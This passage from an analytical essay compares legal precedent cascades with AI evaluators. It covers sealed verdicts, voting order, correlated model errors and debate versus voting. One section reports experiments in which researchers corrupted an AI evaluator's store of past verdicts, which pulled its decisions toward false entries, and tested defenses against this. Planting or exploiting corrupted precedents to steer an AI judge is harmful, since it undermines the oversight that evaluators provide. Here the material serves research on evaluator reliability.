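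Later systems let evaluators consult reasons as well as decisions. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents an evaluator that judges whether an AI agent behaved safely. The system picks a representative tenth or so of past records, and a model that is given the correct label for each one writes reasoning that leads to it. For each new record, the evaluator retrieves the reasoning from the most similar cases. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, its accuracy on one benchmark was 96.1 percent. However, the model writes its reasons after learning the answer, as Taboni says judges do. Given a wrong label, it would presumably write a plausible argument for it, and later evaluators would retrieve that argument too.

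### Whether mistakes spread

In both of these tests, the stored decisions came from people or from labels taken as correct. The tests show that an evaluator can benefit from good precedents, but they don't show what happens once its own verdicts join the store. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied that feedback in agents that carry out tasks. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, they ran three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, which retrieved similar past runs as examples. The agents answered questions about health records, planned driving routes and identified attacks on computer networks. All the memories started with a small set of past runs, and the researchers varied what the agents could add.

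| What entered the memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that an AI evaluator approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that matched the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages are success rates. Storing every run was worse than storing nothing new, clearly so for the first two agents, because the agents copied wrong runs and then stored the copies. The third row is relevant to AI evaluators because a model's verdict determined what later runs would learn from. Using these verdicts helped a great deal with health records but left the driving agent worse off than adding nothing.

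Errors can survive even after someone deletes the faulty entry. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent follows a mistaken rule, records what it did, and later derives the same rule from that record. They propose keeping the raw records, writing new guidance for each task and discarding it afterwards. This outperformed a memory of stored rules in all nine combinations of three benchmarks and three models, though old mistakes can still return through the raw records. Their evidence that errors reproduce themselves is weaker, because it consists of associations between earlier and later rules.

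The closest test with stored verdicts is another experiment by Yao and colleagues, who corrupted a store of past cases. When they flipped a random quarter of the recorded decisions, DeepSeek's decisions shifted 18.3 points toward the false entries. The shift was 40.2 points when the flips targeted the cases the search ranked highest. Having a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts, and showing that decision instead of the stored one, cut the shift to under 10 points. This also introduced new mistakes, and the improvement on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance was 31 to 50 percent, short of their 70 percent goal. Hiding the recorded decisions worked about as well against random errors but less well against targeted ones.

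Yao and colleagues also checked accuracy on 24 simple cases that take one step of arithmetic to answer. DeepSeek was right 79.9 percent of the time without precedents, 93.8 percent with correctly decided precedents and 81.2 percent with wrongly decided ones. The difference between correct and wrong precedents could be chance, but wrong precedents did no visible harm where the model could work out the answer itself.

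None of these studies tested whether an evaluator's early mistake lasts as its own verdicts accumulate over a long series of cases with known answers. Yao et al. planted the errors and measured their effect only on the next decision, while the feedback studies used agents performing tasks. You et al. mention signs of error propagation in the memory of one earlier evaluator, but that memory was used for a single evaluation.

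The evidence is thinnest for verdicts used as training labels. According to You and colleagues, developers already use AI verdicts as training rewards and to filter artificial data. In a related study, *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained chat models, not evaluators, and compared training on detailed safety rules with training on simple rules and example cases. On a test that tries to trick a model into harmful answers, LLaMA-3-8B had a harm score of 38.4 before training, 33.9 after training on the detailed rules and 27.5 after training on the simple rules and cases. GPT-4o had screened the examples in the rule-based set, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored the results. If both models miss the same kind of harmful answer, such an answer could pass the screen and also go undetected in the scoring. Jin and colleagues measured how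 safe and helpful the trained models were, but not whether the models had picked up GPT-4o's mistakes.

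## How can evaluators' judgments be kept independent, and at what cost?

A judge can follow a precedent and still leave her own interpretation on record if she writes it down before looking at the precedent. Suppose Castillo studies the ferry statute and notes "no refund" before opening the rulings by Abbott and Brandt. She still orders the refund, and the court publishes her note with the ruling. The note gives Dunn the same information as a candid opinion would, and it avoids Taboni's objection to opinions because Castillo writes it before she has a result to defend.

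Writing the note takes a few minutes, but keeping it independent of the earlier rulings is harder because the briefs cite them, often on the first page. The passages that cite them may contain the best arguments in the case, so someone would have to remove the results and leave the arguments in. With an AI evaluator, a program can leave the earlier verdicts out of one run and include them in a second, which takes one extra run per item.

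### Sealed verdicts in practice

At scientific conferences, each reviewer already files a score and a written review before reading the other reviews and the authors' reply, and then the reviewers discuss the paper. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the person who opens that discussion pulls the decision towards her own view. They ran the trial at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference, on 1,544 papers that looked borderline and whose reviewers disagreed. For 755 papers, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to join in. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Because they approached both reviewers either way, the two groups had roughly the same mix of participants and differed only in the order. Neither the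 reviewers nor the area chairs, who oversee the discussions, knew about the trial.

Many reviewers did as they were asked, so the most favourable reviewer opened the discussion on 53 percent of papers in the first group and 9 percent in the second. The openers' average initial score, on a scale from 1 to 6, was 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. The first group had 21 percent of its papers accepted and the second had 25 percent, whereas herding behind the opener should have favoured the first group. The gap could easily be chance (p = 0.122). The upper end of the confidence interval is an advantage of only about one percentage point for the first group. Since the requests changed who opened on about 44 percent of papers, that corresponds to an advantage of perhaps two points on the papers where the opener changed.

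Earlier experiments had suggested a larger effect. McGuire and colleagues found in 1987 that the first solution anyone proposed predicted a group's decision better than the members' private opinions did. But the first speakers in that experiment volunteered, and people who volunteer to go first may dominate a discussion even when they speak later.

The ICML trial can't show whether sealed reviews explain its result, because every reviewer had filed one. They may have contributed, since a reviewer who has committed to a score may hold on to it. The reviewers had also read each other's reviews before the first message, so any influence those reviews had was the same in both groups.

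The discussions reduced the spread of reviewers' scores for a paper by about a fifth, while the average score moved by only 0.01 in each group. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a 2000 study by Hofer and colleagues in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion made the two members of a pair agree more with each other, but not with other pairs. If discussion were leading reviewers to the right answer, agreement between pairs should have risen too.

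In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions with known answers, such as how many murders there had been in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat at separate computers in groups of twelve and answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw nothing new, the group's average, or everyone's estimates, depending on the question. They earned money for being close to the truth but not for agreeing with one another.

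Seeing other people's estimates greatly narrowed the spread but did not significantly reduce the group's error. The students nevertheless became more confident. A piece of arithmetic, the diversity prediction theorem, shows how individuals can improve while the group stands still:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

Suppose three judges think that a boat counts as cancelled after 6, 9 and 15 hours, and the right answer is 12. Their average is 10, so the group's squared error is 4. The members' squared errors are 36, 9 and 9, which average 18, and the variance of their answers is 14. If they talk and all settle on 10, each member's squared error is 4 and the variance is zero. The average judge is now much closer to the truth, but the group's average is as wrong as before. An outsider who would have seen answers from 6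 to 15 now sees three answers of 10, and has no reason to suspect that the right one is 12. Lorenz and colleagues call this last change the range reduction effect.

The Zurich students gave their first answers alone, which did not prevent any of this but did preserve a record of how far they had disagreed. A court or grading system that discards first verdicts once evaluators have revised them loses most of the benefit of having sealed the first ones.

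Influence can also improve a group's estimates. In Zurich, the group's error fell slightly when students saw the average. The typical guess was too low, but a few enormous guesses pushed the average far above the truth (2,644 for a population density that is really 184), so seeing the average apparently moved people in the right direction. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and concluded that whether influence helps or harms depends on how the first estimates are distributed and how centralised the network of influence is. A designer would have to know the first estimates to predict the effect, which is another reason to collect them.

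### Who votes first

Evaluators who decide the same case in the same room can all vote at once. At the US Supreme Court's private conference, the Chief Justice instead speaks first and the other justices follow in order of seniority, the reverse of the Sanhedrin's rule. In theory, the order can matter a good deal. Suppose the Chief Justice's signals are right 80 percent of the time, the other eight justices' signals are right 70 percent of the time, and everyone knows this and wants only the right answer.

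If the Chief Justice votes first, everyone follows him, as the other judges followed a slightly more accurate Abbott, and the Court is right 80 percent of the time. If the most junior justice votes first and the Chief Justice last, the Court is right 84.3 percent of the time. This is still a cascade, because two junior justices who agree can lead all the rest to follow them. If all nine write down their votes and reveal them together, the majority is right 91.5 percent of the time. Reversing the order therefore gives just over a third of the gain from voting simultaneously.

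Voting order matters less on a three-judge panel. If the judges are equally accurate, it makes no difference, because two matching votes decide the case whether or not the third judge follows them. If one judge is right 80 percent of the time and the other two are right 70 percent of the time, the panel is right 80 percent of the time when the most accurate judge votes first, and 82.6 percent when that judge votes last or all three vote at the same time.

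These figures probably exaggerate what the Supreme Court would gain. By the time of the conference, the justices have read the briefs and heard each other's questions at argument, and Spaeth and Segal's study suggests that they hold on to their views. A written ballot before the discussion would take almost no effort. The main objection is that a justice who has just written down a vote may find it awkward to change her mind after hearing a good argument. The procedure for AI evaluators has no such awkwardness built in, and running them in parallel is faster than running them in sequence.

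### Keeping some judges in the dark

Circuits can't vote simultaneously, since the same question reaches them years apart. Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, studied the nearest equivalent, which is to make some people, whom he calls guinea pigs, decide early so that their choices reflect their private information rather than the herd. He considers the idea both for a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and for a firm with a new product, and he suggests that firms' promotions are partly an attempt to overcome the herd externality that Banerjee described.

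Judges who rule without seeing earlier rulings may be right less often, but later judges can learn more from their rulings. In the ferry example, Castillo, the third judge, is right 78.4 percent of the time if she sees the first two rulings and 70 percent if she doesn't. Blinding the first two judges doesn't make them less accurate, since they follow their own signals anyway. If the first seven judges rule blind, and the eighth sees all seven rulings and knows they are independent, she is right 87.4 percent of the time. That is better than the 84.5 percent limit when every judge sees all the earlier rulings. The judges after her do better still, because when the first seven have split four to three, the next judges keep using their own signals.

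The table compares several versions, all with p = 0.7. The last row is Castillo's published note, used by every judge.

| Procedure | Correct rulings expected among the first 13 | Accuracy of judges far down the line |
|---|---|---|
| Every judge sees the earlier rulings | 10.5 | 84.5% |
| First 3 judges rule blind | 10.6 | 87.5% |
| First 5 judges rule blind | 10.6 | 90.1% |
| First 7 judges rule blind | 10.3 | 92.1% |
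| All judges rule blind | 9.1 | 70.0% |
| Every judge publishes her own reading, then rules on all the evidence | 11.0 | approaches 100% |

With only thirteen circuits, a blind block of three is slightly better than no block, and a block of seven is slightly worse. The larger block does better from the sixteenth ruling on. Long blind blocks are therefore a poor fit for the federal appeals courts but a good one for evaluators that will decide a question hundreds of times.

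Publishing separate readings does better than every blind block in the table, without giving any litigant a less accurate ruling. A judge who rules blind in the seventh passenger's case is right 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent if she reads the precedents. Many judges would consider ruling blind a breach of their duty to him. The one advantage of blind rulings is that they don't depend on judges' candour. A judge may shade her published reading to match the ruling she expects to make, but she can't shade a ruling towards precedents she hasn't read.

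A gentler alternative is to ask every judge to give the precedents slightly less weight than they deserve. *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation* shows that a planner who cared about all the deciders would ask each one to lean against the answer that currently looks more likely, and to lean harder the more likely it looks. The more the planner cares about later people, the smaller the range of beliefs in which he lets a cascade form. He can also get people to behave this way voluntarily through a scheme of payments. Courts don't pay judges for contrary rulings, though Levy's careerist judges make some anyway.

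Another option is to show each evaluator only some of the earlier verdicts. Theorists have found patterns of partial observation that prevent cascades while still letting the group pool its information. Courts that publish everything could not limit what judges see in this way, but a system that retrieves past verdicts for an AI evaluator already controls how many it shows.

### What should travel with a verdict

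Evaluators who see each other's verdicts should also see how sure the others were. In the graded example, courts that put the chance of a refund at 51 percent and 95 percent issue identical orders. Suppose two courts order refunds with estimates of 55 and 60 percent, and a third refuses one with an estimate of 5 percent. A count of the verdicts favours a refund by two to one, but if the estimates are independent and well calibrated, the combined odds are more than 10 to 1 against it.

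A judge's reported confidence has to describe her own reading of the case before she saw the precedents. Suppose Abbott, Brandt and Castillo each rule for a refund and report how sure they are of the ruling. Abbott says 70 percent, Brandt 84.5 and Castillo, whose own signal pointed the other way, 70. If Dunn multiplies these as if they were independent estimates, she gets odds of about 30 to 1 in favour of a refund, or nearly 97 percent. The correct figure is 70 percent. Brandt's number already includes Abbott's reading, and Castillo's includes both of theirs, so Dunn has counted Abbott's reading three times. A database that saves an AI evaluator's final confidence beside each verdict will produce the same error unless it also records what the evaluator had seen.

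People are influenced by others' confidence even when it is unjustified. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) recorded how people revised their answers to factual questions after seeing someone else's answer and how sure that person was. In their model of these revisions, a group's opinions can converge or split as people keep interacting, so even groups that share their confidence may not reach agreement, let alone the truth. The Zurich students also grew more confident over the five rounds, but their group did not become more accurate. A second reader who relied on their final confidence would have learned less than one who saw only their first guesses.

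Evaluators should pass on evidence rather than just a verdict, since the next evaluator can check a quoted clause or a calculation for herself. Checking takes time, though, and a busy judge will look only at the result unless the opinion states its new evidence briefly and separately. AI evaluators have more time to read, but the reasons they give often omit what influenced them, as the experiment with false dates showed. It is therefore safer to have the system record what went into each of their verdicts than to ask them to explain it.

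### Checking rulings that nobody disputes

Reviewers seldom recheck unanimous rulings, though some are wrong. In Kohli's panel of nine models, all nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 main items and were wrong on about 29 of them. On the other 681, the majority was wrong about 251 times. A reviewer who wants to correct as many mistakes as possible should therefore start with the disputed items, where errors are about four times as common.

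Checking a random sample of agreed verdicts helps estimate how much error the agreement hides. Someone who checked 50 randomly chosen unanimous items would have expected to find four or five mistakes, with less than a 1 percent chance of finding none. If the models' errors had been independent, she would almost certainly have found none. Even a sample that small can show that unanimity is much weaker evidence than the panel's size suggests. The checker must not share the panel's habits, so it should be something like a person or a mechanical test. Rao and Callison-Burch found that even higher-priced models repeated 94.8 percent of another evaluator's most confident errors.

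The same policy would take a lot of the Supreme Court's time. In the graded example, one in fourteen unanimous lines of six rulings is wrong, so the justices would have to hear fourteen such cases, on average, to find one error. That is about a fifth of the cases they now decide after argument in a Term. The justices would also have to ignore the circuits' agreement when they heard these cases. To save the justices' time, a small group of lawyers could first draft an answer from the statute alone, without the case law, and the Court could take only the lines where that answer differed. Each correction would be worth more than an ordinary one, because it would fix the rule for every circuit at once.

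### Which precedents to count

A judge can choose how much weight to give earlier courts' decisions. In a 2016 article, *The Votes of Other Judges*, Adrian Vermeule and Eric Posner, who ran the *Judge AI* experiment with Saran, argued that judges may properly treat their colleagues' votes as information and that in some settings they should. Many legal tests ask whether a rule is clear. If a judge finds a statute clear and then learns that two able colleagues read it the other way, she has evidence about its clarity that rereading it wouldn't have given her. On this view, a judge who ignores her colleagues' votes loses useful evidence.

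The argument is strongest when the colleagues formed their views separately. If the second colleague merely followed the first, the judge has learned of only one contrary reading and would be wrong to count it as two. Posner and Vermeule's proposal would therefore be safer to adopt if judges wrote their ballots before discussion.

Bruhl, who described the list of considerations in *Tinklenberg*, also asks how much weight the Supreme Court should give to agreement among lower courts. One reason to defer is that the lower courts are probably right, and another is that settled law lets people plan. Whether the courts judged independently matters only to the first reason. A pension fund that has planned around a rule for fifteen years will suffer from a change whether or not the tenth circuit to adopt it thought the question through. If an opinion cites "the agreement of ten circuits" without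 specifying the reason for deferring, readers may mistake people's reliance on the rule for evidence that the rule is correct.

To weigh the rulings as evidence, a lawyer could count only those that seem independent. Suppose three of ten circuits ruled within a few months of one another without citing each other, and the other seven cite those three. If each independent ruling has a probability p = 0.7 of being right, the three support their answer by about 13 to 1, while ten independent rulings would support it by more than 4,700 to 1. Thirteen to 1 is the safer figure, though it is too low if some of the seven studied the statute closely and would have said so if they had disagreed.

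Citations are an imperfect guide to whether a court ruled independently. A court may follow another without citing it, as federal trial judges did when they followed precedent on the sentencing guidelines without showing it in their reasons. A court may also cite ten others after doing all its own work. A rule that discounts late rulings must exempt those that disagree with the earlier ones. A court that rules against nine others can't have been copying them, so its ruling deserves at least full weight.

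Designers of AI systems don't have to guess which earlier verdicts an evaluator saw. A program can record them with each new verdict and count only the verdicts reached without seeing any. This takes one extra database field, but that field can't show which old verdicts a model absorbed in training.

### Choosing models that fail differently

AI evaluators can make the same errors without copying one another, and the usual remedy is to combine models from different companies. This helped very little in Kohli's main test. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same company and averaged 0.39 when they came from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven companies reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

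The correlations between individual pairs varied much more, from 0.16 to 0.60. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the most similar pair counts as 1.25 votes and the least similar pair as 1.7, which is most of what all nine models provide. A designer should therefore choose models by measuring their errors rather than by who made them. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items with known answers, so the measurement is practical wherever someone can supply that many reliable answers. It has to be repeated when the models change.

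A panel's members should be accurate as well as make different errors, because a weak model may differ from the others mainly by being wrong more often. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy was about average for the panel but whose errors closely matched those of two other members, raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 1.3 percentage points. Six of the nine models were like this, in that removing any one of them improved the panel, but removing Qwen3-32B, the most accurate member, lowered its accuracy. A panel can also be small, since five of these models, on average, provided 90 percent of the independence of all nine.

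More sophisticated ways of combining the votes help little. When Kohli weighted each model by its accuracy, which he could do only because he knew the right answers, accuracy on the main data set rose from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. He expected 94 percent from independent voters. A method that estimates each model's error rates without knowing the answers lowered accuracy to 70.7 percent. Across four data sets, the best stable method closed at most 11 percent of the gap. He calculates that halving the average correlation, to 0.20, would make the panel worth 3.5 independent votes and close about half of the gap. He leaves open whether models built on different designs, specialised training or panels that include people could reduce the correlation that much.

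### Should AI panels vote or discuss?

Several models can also discuss a question before voting, but comparisons published in 2025 mostly favour separate votes. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li studied the usual procedure, in which models exchange arguments for several rounds and then take a majority vote. On seven sets of test questions, the vote produced most of the improvement over a single model. They also concluded from a mathematical model of debate that the exchange alone doesn't raise a model's expected chance of being right. Discussion persuades models to abandon right answers as well as wrong ones.

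In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg and colleagues varied how the models reached a decision. Voting did better than consensus on reasoning tasks, while consensus did slightly better on knowledge tasks. Adding models improved the results, but adding rounds of discussion before the vote made them worse. These results agree with Lorenz and colleagues' finding that repeated exposure to other people's answers reduces diversity faster than it reduces error.

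Answering questions differs from grading, where models may all be drawn to the same surface features. Ma and colleagues tested graders directly in *Judging with Many Minds*. When graders debated, their biases, such as a preference for longer answers, grew stronger after the first round and persisted in later rounds. A setup in which another model read the graders' separate verdicts and made the decision was more resistant to bias. This resembles the sealed verdict followed by revision, except that a separate model does the revising.

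Discussion should work better when one model has found something the others can check, such as a counterexample to a proof. This may explain the gains Du and colleagues found from debate on factual questions. A reasonable rule is to collect separate verdicts, keep them on record, and open a discussion only on items where they differ. Extra runs are then needed only for the disputed items, which were about two thirds of the total in Kohli's main test. This rule will not correct errors on which the whole panel agrees.

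### When following is the better policy

Keeping judgments independent has drawbacks for individual judges and the people whose cases they decide. A thirteenth judge who refuses to look at the precedents will be right 70 percent of the time when she could be right 84 percent of the time. If independent evaluators decide two passengers' identical claims, the passengers will get different answers 42 percent of the time, and the one who loses will have a grievance that statistics about the whole group can't resolve. Each independent evaluator also repeats work that someone has already done.

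Whether that price is worth paying depends mainly on how many later decisions the reading will inform. Suppose a company can buy any number of independent readings of a question, each right 70 percent of the time, and will apply the majority's answer to every identical claim. A wrong decision on one claim is as bad as paying for two readings. For a single claim, one reading is enough. For 13 claims, the company should buy three. For the 1,000 passengers, it should buy 37, which cuts the expected number of wrong decisions from 300 to about 5. Once it has those 37 readings, every evaluator should follow the stored answer without rereading the question, because another reading would cost more than the errors it prevented.

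The same reasoning applies to a line of courts. Early judges' independent readings are valuable because many later judges can learn from them, and that information is lost when early judges defer. The last judge has no successors, so she should follow whatever the evidence favours. American practice partly fits this pattern, since the first judges to rule have no one to follow. But the third judge already has reason to defer, with ten circuits still to come, and no rule requires her to decide independently.

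An evaluator should also defer to an earlier one who was much better placed to judge. The majority verdict of 40 independent evaluators who are each right 60 percent of the time is about as accurate as the verdict of one who is right 90 percent of the time. A general-purpose model checking a specialist's verdict may help more by finding new facts than by voting. Independence matters little on easy questions, because two evaluators who are each right 99 percent of the time leave almost no errors to correct.

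Following earlier decisions also makes sense when people need a single answer more than the best one, as with the number of hours after which a delayed boat counts as cancelled. Passengers and ferry companies can adapt to nine hours or ten, but hardly to a rule that changes from one judge to the next. In such cases a wrong answer does little harm, and each further interpretation mostly adds uncertainty.

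The calculation of 37 readings assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent. If one model misreads the ferry statute the same way every time, the other 36 readings add no information, and the company would do better to pay one lawyer instead.
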